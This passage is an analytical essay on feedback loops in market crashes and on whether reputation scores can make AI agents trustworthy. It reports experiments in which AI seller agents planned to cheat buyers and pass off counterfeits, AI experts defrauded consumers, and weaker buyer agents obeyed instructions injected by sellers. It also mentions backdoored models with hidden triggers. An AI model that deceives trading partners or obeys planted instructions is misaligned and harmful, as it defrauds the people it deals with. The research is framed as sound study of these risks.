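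The fall then spread to individual shares, where it was more extreme. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that dealers never expected anyone to accept.

### Was the sale to blame?

The regulators treated the sale as the trigger for the fall, at a time when traders were already nervous. A day later, CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, responded with figures suggesting that the seller was less important. The seller made up less than 5% of the volume sold in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it did more than half of its selling while the price was rising.

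The 5% figure has the same weakness as the program's rule, because it compares the seller's trades with a volume that counted the same contracts each time they changed hands. Net figures suggest the program played a larger role. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors cutting their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, 35,000 of them through the program, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. If everyone else had behaved the same way without the program, these buyers would have wanted slightly more contracts than the other sellers sold. CME Group also had a commercial interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

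Kirilenko and colleagues tested another suspicion, that the fast traders panicked, using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 most active accounts among those that traded all day while holding little. They found that the second-to-second relationship between these traders' holdings and the price did not change significantly as the price collapsed. The traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they were unlikely to absorb a sale of 75,000.

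The slower intermediaries did change their pattern, but they never held more than 1,500 contracts, too few to make up the difference. The test was also based on a single collapse that lasted minutes, so it could have missed a modest change in the fast traders' behaviour.

This result should worry anyone who tests AI agents one at a time. The sale program followed its instructions, and the fast traders behaved much as they had on three ordinary days, so testing either on 5 May might have revealed no fault.

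The study and the official report shouldn't count as independent evidence. The regulators drew partly on an early version of the study, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld (2017) offers a different explanation, developed with Bart Yueshen. Normally, when somebody sells heavily in one market, arbitrageurs buy there and immediately sell the same asset in another, which connects the seller with buyers elsewhere. Seconds before the crash, the asset's prices in different markets moved unusually far apart. Menkveld takes this as a sign that arbitrage had weakened, leaving the seller with only the buyers in its own market.

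Both this and the regulators' account could be true, because with fewer buyers each sale moves the price further, which raises g. The regulators thought arbitrageurs might have been unable or unwilling to keep up because prices were moving so fast, in which case the loop partly caused arbitrage to fail. Menkveld's price gaps appeared before the steepest fall but after the program had been selling for more than ten minutes, so their timing doesn't show whether the loop or the failure of arbitrage came first.

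The US government later accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash. Like the regulators, they blamed the state of the market and the disruptive way the seller carried out its order.

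### When a digital dollar fell to 65 cents

The crash of 10 October 2025 involved a loop in exchanges' own rules. The crash took place mainly in perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date that let people bet on a cryptocurrency's price with mostly borrowed money. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to take a $10,000 position. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange sells the position once the price has fallen by about 9%, which is called liquidation.

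The exchange sells at any price, and the sale pushes the price towards the point at which the next trader's position must close. *Where does the criticality live* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) describes the October crash as the largest of its kind, with more than $19 billion of positions closed across about 1.6 million accounts. It began at 20:50 UTC, when US President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports.

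The pricing of USDe during the crash shows what happens when premise 3 fails. USDe is a digital token designed to be worth one US dollar. Traders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, could use it as collateral for their other positions. *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2025) reports that Binance valued this collateral using the price in its own order book. That price fell to $0.65, while USDe still traded at $0.99 on two other exchanges, Curve and Uniswap.

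Suppose a trader had 10,000 USDe as collateral and needed at least $8,000 to keep its positions open. At $0.99 the collateral was worth $9,900 and the trader was safe. At $0.65 it was worth $6,500, so Binance would start closing the trader's positions. Any USDe sold in the process would go into the same order book that Binance used to value everyone's USDe. That would lower the next valuation, and more traders would fall short.

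The price of USDe on Binance accurately reflected what buyers there were paying at that moment, but it was a poor measure of the collateral's value, since holders could still redeem USDe with its issuer, Ethena, and redeemed about $2 billion within a day. Two other tokens representing deposited cryptocurrency fell roughly 80–90% below the value of the assets behind them.

Binance later paid about $283 million to users whose collateral it had marked down too far between 21:36 and 22:16. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that the exchange acknowledged "technical issues" and then promised another $300 million to users who had faced forced liquidations.

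Some people blamed USDe for the whole crash. The head of OKX, a rival of Binance, claimed that a Binance promotion paying 12% a year on USDe had encouraged traders to borrow against it, and that this had turned a market shock into a systemic breakdown. Binance denied the claim.

The order of events counts against this claim. According to CoinGecko, liquidations peaked at 21:15, with $3.21 billion in one minute. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* reports that USDe started to fall between 21:20 and 21:42, when bitcoin and ether were already reaching their lows, and hit its own low between 21:42 and 21:51. So the USDe loop probably deepened the crash on Binance, but it came too late to have started the main fall. Galaxy also reports that 75% of liquidations took place on two other exchanges, Hyperliquid and Bybit. Galaxy has a financial interest in both Binance and Hyperliquid,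 but its account is consistent with Hyperliquid's public trading record, which shows that most of the forced selling there was over by 21:20.

Binance could have avoided much of the problem by using another compressed signal, the median price across exchanges. The median of $0.65, $0.99 and $0.99 is $0.99, and sales on Binance alone would hardly have moved it. Valuing a token by what its issuer will pay for it would be even steadier. Binance was already moving towards this approach when the crash happened, and the lending service Aave had fixed USDe's value to that of another digital dollar. Galaxy objects that fixing the value only replaces one risk with another. If the issuer ran out of money, the fixed value would hide it, and the lender would go on accepting worthless collateral.

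### How many sales each forced sale triggered

Although loops are easy to see in hindsight, they are hard to measure because exchanges rarely publish which sales were forced. Hyperliquid does publish this, and Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used its records to estimate g during the October crash. Garcia Seuma multiplied the effect of forced sales on the price by the amount of selling that each fall in price forced.

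| Time (UTC) | Fall in price per $10 million of forced sales | Forced sales per 1% fall | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 0.10% | $3.1 million | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | 0.10% | $9.8 million | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | 0.03% | $58.7 million | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | 0.21% | $6.8 million | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | 2.38% | $0.1 million | 0.03 |

Even at the peak, each forced sale triggered only about a fifth of another, so the loop would have turned one sale into about 1.25 in total, far from a runaway process. After 21:20 each sale moved the price much further, but far fewer positions were left to close.

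A second estimate comes from comparing the $644 million of forced sales that reached the order book in the first half hour with the total of $733 million over nearly 16 hours. The ratio of 1.14 gives a g of 0.12. This assumes that the tariff news directly caused every forced sale in the first half hour. If earlier forced sales had triggered half of them, the ratio would be 2.28 and g would be 0.56. The estimate in the table is better because it doesn't depend on this assumption, though it averages over periods in which conditions changed quickly.

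Hyperliquid also had a backstop fund that took over failing positions instead of selling them in the open market. It absorbed 63% of the forced selling after the crash began. In the exchange's worst minute, it took $576 million of the $641 million of forced selling, so only about a tenth reached the order book. An exchange without such a fund might have had a higher g.

The study's more serious limit is that it covers only one exchange. Sales on Hyperliquid could lower prices on Binance and force sales there, which could then push prices down on Hyperliquid. Suppose there were two equal exchanges, and each dollar of forced sales on one triggered 15 cents of further sales there and 40 cents on the other. Measuring either exchange alone would give a g of 0.15, while g for the whole market would be 0.55. Garcia Seuma accepts that a low figure within one exchange doesn't rule out a much stronger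 loop between exchanges.

This evidence suggests that the crash probably began when a large shock hit traders who had borrowed heavily and found few buyers, and that feedback made it worse by an unknown amount. Agents can't count on predicting such a crash. In the earlier of the two papers, Garcia Seuma found no reliable warning signs before seven crashes. Warning signs seemed to appear in the price before five of them, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news. Buying and selling became more persistently one-sided before all six crashes with suitable data, but the effect was too weak to predict any particular one.

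### How a reason can stop a loop

Some loops depend on what people believe about a falling price. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to limit losses by selling automatically as prices fell. These sales seemed too small to explain such a large crash. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) offers an explanation based on how investors also learn from prices.

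A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a share is worth $100 and a fund has to sell for reasons that have nothing to do with its value. Buyers who know this will take the shares for a discount of $2. Buyers who don't know it suspect that the seller has bad news, so each $1 fall in the price lowers their estimate of the share's value by 80 cents. They still want their $2 discount, but now from a lower starting point. The price has to fall by an amount d that satisfies

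d = 2 + 0.8d

which gives $10. This is the feedback formula again, with g equal to 0.8. Now add some portfolio insurance, just enough for each $1 fall to bring sales that lower the price by another 10 cents:

| | Buyers know why the fund is selling | Buyers suspect bad news |
|---|---|---|
| No portfolio insurance | Price falls $2.00 | Price falls $10.00 |
| Some portfolio insurance | Price falls $2.22 | Price falls $20.00 |

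The same small amount of insurance costs 22 cents in one case and $10 in the other. Buyers reasonably suspect bad news when a price falls, since a fall often does mean that somebody knows something. But when they defer to the price, they don't make the purchases that would have stopped the fall.

According to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, Gennotte and Leland calculated that insurance on 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if nobody else knew the insurers' plans. The article also cites the economist Merton Miller, who thought announcing the sales in advance might have brought in buyers sooner.

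Something similar may have happened to individual shares in 2010. As prices dropped, some firms' systems shut down automatically, and their staff had to decide whether to go on trading. They wondered whether the prices came from faulty data, and some feared there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. Many then offered worse prices or stopped buying. A short explanation that a fund was hedging its shares might have reassured a few of them.

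*Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991) models sellers who announce the size of their orders in advance. In the model, an announcement shows that the trade isn't based on private information, so buyers have no reason to lower their estimates of the asset's value. It also gives buyers time to prepare. Sellers who announce usually pay less to trade, but the effect on everyone else could be good or bad.

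Sellers who reveal their reasons may hurt those who don't. Suppose a buyer receives ten sell orders, four of them from people with bad news, so the chance that any one seller has bad news is 40%. If three of the six harmless sellers identify themselves, four of the remaining seven sellers have bad news, or 57%. The three harmless sellers who stayed silent will then get worse prices.

The 2010 seller told nobody how much it planned to sell, as CME Group pointed out in its defence. An announcement would have worked only if buyers had believed it, and a seller with bad news would also have every reason to say "This is only a hedge". A broker that could see the fund's $75 billion portfolio could have confirmed that the fund had shares to protect. But the sale could still have carried information, since the fund may have chosen that day because it expected prices to fall. An announcement could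 also have let other traders sell first and buy back more cheaply once the fund had pushed the price down.

Knowing the reason for a signal also can't stop a loop that runs on fixed rules. On 10 October 2025 everyone could read about the tariffs, but the exchanges kept closing positions because their rules depended only on prices. Someone who knows that a sale is forced may decide to buy, but the sale still goes ahead.

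### Pauses and rate limits

The five-second pause in 2010 worked without anyone learning why the price was falling. Many investors place stop orders, which sell automatically when the price reaches a set level, and one stop order can trigger the next. CME's system checks whether a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. If so, it pauses trading but still lets people add, change and cancel orders. Trading then restarts with an auction like the one that opens the market each day.

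In the model, a pause lowers g by giving buyers time to return, so each later sale moves the price less. The E-mini's price steadied as soon as trading resumed. We can't tell from one case whether it would have kept falling without the pause, but regulators found the evidence persuasive. The SEC and the stock exchanges soon introduced five-minute trading halts for any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes.

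Trading pauses have drawbacks even when they work. If the bad news is real, a pause keeps the price wrong for longer and prevents people who need to sell from doing so. Traders who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it starts. A pause in one market can also push sellers into another, which is partly why CME Group called for the same rules everywhere.

Pauses that each firm chooses for itself can make a crash worse. In 2010, many trading firms stopped when prices looked strange, which was sensible for each firm but removed the buyers the market needed. One AI agent that stops and asks for reasons whenever a price moves sharply would be safe, but thousands of them could cause the shortage of buyers they were trying to avoid. A market-wide pause avoids this because nobody can sell while the buyers are thinking.

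A rate limit slows selling without stopping it. The 2010 program's limit was a share of trading volume, so it rose as the loop generated more trading. A fixed limit would have been more robust. Within the previous year, the same fund company had taken about five hours to make a trade at least as large. Selling 75,000 contracts over five hours means selling an average of 250 a minute, compared with 3,750 a minute over 20 minutes. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compared the price falls in five crashes with those predicted by a general model of trading costs. The temporary falls in 1987 and 2010 were larger than predicted, which they link to rapid selling. The fall in 1929, when people sold more slowly, was smaller than predicted.

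Selling more slowly keeps the fund exposed to the market for longer. If the price drops steadily by 2% during a five-hour sale of $4.1 billion, the fund receives about $41 million less than it would have by selling everything at the starting price. That might still be less than it would lose by causing a crash and selling into it.

Rate limits can also block the actions that would calm a market. As traffic rose on 10 October 2025, Binance slowed the connections that trading programs use, and some traders couldn't cancel orders or adjust their collateral. A better limit would restrict new sales but still let people add collateral.

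Exchanges have a harsher way to break the loop, called auto-deleveraging. In Chitra's example, if the price drops 12% before the exchange can close the trader's position, the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the trader put up. If such losses add up to more than the exchange's reserves can cover, it closes the positions of traders who had bet on a fall and uses part of their profits to cover the rest. These closures don't require sales on the order book, so they don't directly push the price down.

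Hyperliquid used this method to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that it took $45 million to $51.7 million more from the winning traders than necessary. Some of those traders may have bet on a fall only to protect cryptocurrency they owned. Losing that protection would have given them a reason to sell their holdings, which could restart the loop. Galaxy says auto-deleveraging contributed to the crash, while Garcia Seuma credits the exchange's backstop with holding g down. Both could be right, since taking over failing positions and closing winning ones affect different traders.

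A marketplace for purchasing agents could limit how quickly buyers act on fraud flags, for example by letting them cancel no more than a tenth of a supplier's orders each day until somebody has investigated. An honest supplier might then keep enough cash to deliver on time, so the first flag wouldn't cause late deliveries that lead to more flags. But if the supplier was a fraud, buyers still waiting to cancel could lose money they would have saved by cancelling at once.

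## When a reputation score can be relied on

Slowing buyers down can stop their reactions from distorting a signal, but the signal may have been wrong from the start. Premise 4 requires that its source had a reason to be accurate. The sources of a reputation score are the buyers who report on their orders, the service that combines the reports, and the supplier whose conduct the reports describe. Any of them may gain from a misleading score.

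### From reports to a score

A standard way to turn reports into a score is the beta reputation formula:

score = (good orders + 1) / (all orders + 2)

The result is the chance that the next order will go well, assuming the buyer began by treating every success rate as equally likely. The table shows this chance for suppliers A and B, who had the same overall record but failed on different orders. The last column shows how uncertain the buyer should still be about each supplier's true success rate.

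| Record | Orders that went well | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, all orders | 98 of 100 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| B, small orders | 98 of 98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B, large orders | 0 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| A, large orders | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| New supplier | None yet | 0.50 | 0.29 |

A supplier with 74 good orders out of 98 would score 0.75, the same as A on its two large orders. One more success would raise A's score to 0.80 and barely change the other supplier's. A buyer therefore needs the number of orders as well as the score.

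The formula also assumes that the supplier doesn't change. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity* that Jøsang and Ismail, who proposed the Beta Reputation System in 2002, required behaviour to be "representable by a fixed probability distribution, invariantly in time". Suppose a supplier completes 98 orders perfectly and then installs new software that fails every time. Its score won't drop below 0.9 until the 11th failure, or below 0.5 until the 99th.

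A service can respond faster by giving old reports less weight. If each new report cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the score falls below 0.5 after seven failures. But the record then never counts for more than ten orders' worth of evidence, so even a perfect supplier can't score above 0.92.

### Predicting conduct and punishing misconduct

A reputation score can help buyers predict what a supplier will do. It can also punish a supplier that cheats, because buyers who see a low score go elsewhere, and the prospect of losing them gives the supplier a reason to behave. A reliability rating for a model of pump does only the first job, since a pump can't try harder to avoid a bad review. The two jobs need different things:

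| Condition | Needed to predict? | Needed to punish? |
|---|---|---|
| The name still refers to the same supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Reports are honest | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour is stable | Yes | No |
| A new name is costly | Only to keep bad records from disappearing | Yes |
| The supplier wants future business | No | Yes |

The punishment for cheating also has to outweigh the gain. Suppose the pump supplier earns $9,000 by filling the $90,000 order honestly, but could keep the whole $90,000 by sending nothing. Cheating would bring in an extra $81,000, the profit on nine honest orders. The score deters the supplier only if a bad report would cost it more than that in future business. A score that keeps a supplier honest on $100 orders may therefore not protect a buyer who places a much larger one.

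### When a new name costs nothing

A supplier may be able to drop a bad record by registering again. Newcomers start at 0.50 under the beta formula, so B could raise its score on large orders from 0.25 this way.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market in which people can easily change their names. Players meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. A fraction α of the players leaves each period, and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

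When players have permanent names, they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period, so it is in everyone's interest to cooperate. But a cheat who can freely change names can escape punishment by coming back as a newcomer. If the players threatened to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end cooperation across the whole market.

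The players can do better by making newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record of their own. Changing names then means paying the dues again. The average player earns, per period,

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each period, compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore have to suffer some distrust, even though they have done nothing wrong.

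In practice, the dues can be milder than being cheated. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and a new seller might have to accept lower prices. The purchasing agent would be imposing dues if it ordered only 50 pumps from an unknown supplier.

An explicit entry fee also discourages people from escaping a bad reputation by rejoining under a new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep poor, honest participants out. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per marketplace. Encryption can prevent the intermediary from learning which pseudonym went to whom. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue pseudonyms to the people or companies that run them, because one company can run any number of agents.

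### Fake buyers and invented praise

A supplier can also use many names at once. Suppose B creates 20 fake buyers, and each reports one successful large order. B's score on large orders then rises from 0.25 to 21/24, or about 0.88.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating false identities. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions.

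Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that every nontrivial symmetric reputation function can be manipulated with fake identities. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of reports, not on who made them. Suppose an attacker invents a copy of every participant in the market and every report between them. The copy of the most trusted supplier has the same pattern of reports as the original, so a symmetric function has to give it the same score.

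Hu and colleagues conclude from this proof that no score for AI agents can resist fake identities. But *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* notes that Cheng and Friedman also found asymmetric functions that can resist them. An asymmetric function can start from participants the buyer already trusts. The purchasing agent might count a report only if it comes from a company it has dealt with, or from one that such a company vouches for. Twenty fake buyers who praise B and one another would then have no effect. But a purchasing agent new to the market would have nobody to start from.

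Sellers can also skip the rating system and praise themselves in their advertisements. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI buyers would believe such praise. In a simulated market built at Microsoft, AI agents bought from other AI agents that represented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses added fake awards to their descriptions, such as a Michelin guide listing. Others claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted invented reviews, tried to scare buyers away from competitors, or inserted text that looked like instructions to the buyer's agent.

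Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to sellers that used fake awards and invented reviews. Inserted instructions often diverted all of the weaker models' payments, including GPT-4o's. The market had no rating system, so the experiment tested whether agents believed what sellers wrote about themselves, not how they would use an independent score.

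Bansal and colleagues also found that buyers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever accepted the third. If buyers don't compare offers, suppliers aren't punished for poor scores, and a fast supplier with a poor score can outsell a slow one with an excellent score. All these models are at least a year old, so an operator should test whether its own agent also favors the first offer.

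### Reports that are too kind

Ratings from real buyers can mislead too. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that about 95% of listings on one large rental platform had near-top ratings. They also cite Filippas and colleagues (2022), who found that much of the rise in online ratings came from laxer standards rather than better service.

In such a market, a top rating is only weak evidence that a supplier is good. Suppose five in six suppliers are good, and that 98% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones have top ratings, so that 95% of all suppliers have one. By Bayes' rule, a top rating raises the probability that a supplier is good from 83% to only 86%, while any lower rating cuts it to 33%. The purchasing agent should therefore give much more weight to a lower rating than to a top one.

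Buyers have reasons to rate sellers generously. According to Friedman and Resnick, eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, apparently because users feared getting negative comments in return. One buyer whose order had gone wrong received a cheque for more than the purchase price, with a request not to leave a bad comment. An AI buyer may not fear an awkward exchange, but its operator might still accept money in return for not leaving a bad comment.

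One remedy is to pay buyers for their reports in a way that rewards honesty. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, study schemes that do this by comparing reports from different buyers. Suppose a buyer whose order went well thinks there is a 90% chance that another buyer's order also went well, while a buyer whose order went badly thinks that chance is 60%. The service compares each report with another buyer's, and pays $1 if both are "good" and $4 if both are "bad".

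| What happened | Average payment for reporting "good" | Average payment for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Order went well | $0.90 | $0.40 |
| Order went badly | $0.60 | $1.60 |

A buyer earns the most by reporting honestly, as long as the other buyers do too. The supplier would have to offer a buyer more than $1 for a false "good" report, and the service can raise that amount by increasing all the payments. But buyers who collude could all report "bad" and collect $4 each, so the service also has to guard against collusion.

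### When buyers can't tell whether they were cheated

Even an honest buyer can report only what it knows. A company that pays for a new pump motor may never learn that a $20 seal would have fixed the fault. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1 agents in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*.

Four experts competed for four consumers over 16 rounds. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. A major treatment cost the expert $6 and solved either problem, while a minor one cost $2 and solved only the small one. A solved problem was worth $10 to the consumer. In the version without rules against fraud, an expert could give the minor treatment for a big problem, give the major treatment for a small one, or charge for the major treatment after giving the minor one.

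In half the markets, consumers could recognise experts from earlier rounds. They could not see how an expert had treated other consumers, so this recognition was the only kind of reputation in the experiment. The table shows how often experts under-treated big problems. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with almost the same design.

| Experts | Consumers can't recognise experts | Consumers can recognise experts |
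|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| AI agents with no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% |
| AI agents told to maximise their own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| AI agents told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |

A one-sentence instruction to the experts mattered far more than whether consumers could recognise them. Being able to recognise experts raised consumers' combined earnings per market over the 16 rounds from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated objective, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when the experts were selfish. Consumers would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market.

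Recognition did little because the consumers didn't use it to punish anyone. They chose mainly on price, and kept going back to cheap experts even while losing money. A public score might have worked better, since consumers would have had a warning before their first bad experience, but only if they had paid attention to it.

A public score would also have missed some of the fraud. A consumer could tell it had been under-treated if its problem remained unsolved, but if it paid the higher price and its problem was solved, it couldn't tell whether the problem had been big or small. An overcharged consumer might therefore honestly have reported a good experience.

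A liability rule worked better than recognition. In separate single-round markets, Erlei and Meub made experts liable for solving the consumer's problem. This ruled out under-treatment, and every consumer took part, whereas most markets without the rule collapsed. Experts with selfish objectives or no objectives still overcharged.

### Sellers with nothing left to lose

A reputation score no longer deters cheating by a supplier that is about to leave the market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites Cabral and Hortaçsu's (2010) finding that eBay sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left. Some may have left because their feedback had worsened, so the increase may not all be due to deliberate cheating.

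If suppliers could sell their names, they would have a reason to behave well until they left, because bad behavior would lower the sale price. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis that works this way. But the buyer would acquire a score that someone else had earned, so the score would be a worse predictor of the buyer's behavior.

Lei and colleagues tested whether AI sellers would take advantage of such weaknesses. In their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. An honest sale earned the seller $4 on a high-quality product or $1 on a low-quality one, but passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and gave the seller a thumbs up or down.

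Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them to find out whether they intended to exploit the rating system:

| Plan | How often sellers intended it |
|---|---|
| Cheat near the end, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Return under a new identity to lose a bad record | 63% |
| Cheat at the start, before any ratings appear | 43% |
| Build a good record on cheap goods, then cheat on valuable ones | 23% |
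| Cheat while recent bad ratings are still waiting to appear | 16% |

The fourth plan would produce a record like supplier B's. These plans are stated intentions, though, and the sellers cheated much less than they could have. About 13% of sales in the market with ratings alone were counterfeit. The sellers also had instructions to pursue only profit and permission to advertise any quality they liked, so the figures may not apply to agents with other instructions.

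The experiment provides little evidence about how well ratings deter cheating, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and always did. No seller therefore lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller that knew this and cared only about profit would have cheated every time. But the sellers were told in their instructions that some products might not sell, so they may have believed that their ratings mattered.

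### Can an AI agent have a reputation?

Lasting names, honest reports and costly new identities are problems for human sellers as well. Hu and colleagues argue that AI agents have a deeper problem, which makes reputation the wrong tool for them altogether. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reputation works only for something that persists under its name, behaves consistently, suffers from a bad record and can't cheaply become somebody else.
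2. An AI agent has no fixed make-up. Its operator can replace the model, the prompt, the tools or the memory while keeping the name.
3. Its character isn't stable even when nobody replaces anything, because prompts and long conversations can change it.
4. Punishment doesn't teach it anything. The model's internal settings stay the same during use, and an operator can erase any memory of the punishment.
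5. Copies and new names cost almost nothing.

They conclude that a score can't be a basis for trust because it describes only a name, not whatever is acting under that name. They compare scoring an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose separate identities may not share memories. They would restrict agents in advance and monitor them as they work, rather than rate them afterwards.

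The first step combines what is needed for prediction with what is needed for punishment. The fourth step doesn't prevent a score from predicting, since a pump's reliability rating predicts well even though the pump can't suffer from a bad record. It doesn't prevent punishment either, as long as the punishment reaches someone who can change the agent. If buyers stop ordering from a pricing agent that misleads them, the agent's operator loses money and has a reason to rewrite the prompt.

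The second step is correct, and it does the most damage. How much depends on how often operators change their agents and on when they choose to do it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operator has changed the pump supplier's agent so much that the old record is irrelevant. The purchasing agent should then lower its estimate from 0.97 to about 0.92:

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.92

Routine upgrades like this make a score less precise, but it is still far better than nothing. A dishonest operator, however, can wait for the $90,000 order and make the change just before accepting it. Hu and colleagues say that an agent's score is systematically misleading and not just imprecise. That is true of the dishonest operator's score, but they don't show that it is true in general.

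On the third step, they cite evidence that therapy-style and philosophical conversations make models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. Selling pumps rarely involves either, and a record of ordinary orders already includes the effects of ordinary drift. Hidden triggers are more worrying, because researchers have trained models that behave well until they see a particular cue, and no number of normal orders would reveal this. An attacker can also take over a well-behaved agent by planting instructions in a message, then exploit the trust the agent has earned.

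Friedman and Resnick analysed the problem in the fifth step for people in 2001. It is more severe for AI agents because an operator can create thousands of them in minutes, but the same remedies are available.

Hu and colleagues consider several objections, including that companies have reputations despite having no bodies or feelings. They answer that shareholders, executives and employees suffer when a company's reputation is damaged. But most AI agents also have people behind them who can lose money. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for today's services, where the operator is usually identifiable, but they expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents and as agents appear that nobody owns. Even if it does, the purchasing agent can still refuse to deal with a supplier that has no identifiable operator.

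Another objection is that marketplace reviews already work well. One reply is that products don't change after the review and manufacturers are liable for defects. This is a good reason to limit changes to agents after they are scored and to hold their developers liable for faults, but a weaker reason to give up on scores.

They are more convincing about technical progress. Better training might make an agent's character more stable, but the operator could still replace the model. If agents kept learning, they could learn from punishment, so a score would deter them more effectively. But their behaviour would also keep changing, which would make the score a less reliable guide to what they would do next.

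### What the score should be attached to

The argument against relying on scores is strongest when they are attached only to a name, as in the ERC-8004 registries. The name belongs to a cryptocurrency wallet, and according to Hu and colleagues, an operator can replace the software behind the wallet and keep the reputation. Almost no feedback in the registries comes with proof of payment, so a buyer who sees a high score usually can't check that the reported orders took place, let alone that the same software would handle the next one.

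A score could cover all the agents a company operates. This makes punishment much stronger. If an operator runs 50 agents that each earn $9,000 a month, cheating on the pump order would gain it $81,000 but put $450,000 a month at risk. The score would predict less precisely, because 49 good agents could hide a bad one, but a buyer could also check the agent's own record. Operators could still escape a bad score by setting up new companies, though this costs more than creating a new agent.

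A reputation score could belong to one exact combination of model, prompt, tools and memory. Hu and colleagues recommend this, using cryptography to link an agent's identity to its configuration. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. They seem to accept that a score can be useful while the configuration stays the same.

Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. If correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt resets the score, a supplier with 100 orders goes back to 0.50 for no good reason. An agent that remembers its customers changes its memory with every order, so a strict rule would never let it build a record. But if the rule ignores small changes, an operator could hide a harmful instruction in one. Attaching the score to a fixed configuration also does little to punish the operator, who can abandon that configuration and start another.

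A supplier could post a bond that it loses if it cheats. Lei and colleagues ran a second version of their market in which sellers could attach an $8 bond to a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the bond. A seller that cheated and lost the challenge lost $2 instead of making $6. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating on a bonded product earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above one quarter.

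| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' benefit after paying | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. In further runs, sellers could talk to one another and received messages about financial pressure. Bonds almost eliminated counterfeits when the pressure came from higher platform fees or debt, but had little effect during a price war (8.0 counterfeit sales, compared with 9.8 without). Counterfeits were much rarer in all of these runs than in the original market with ratings alone, so the messages seem to have changed sellers' behaviour at least as much as the bonds did, but five runs per condition are too few to show why.

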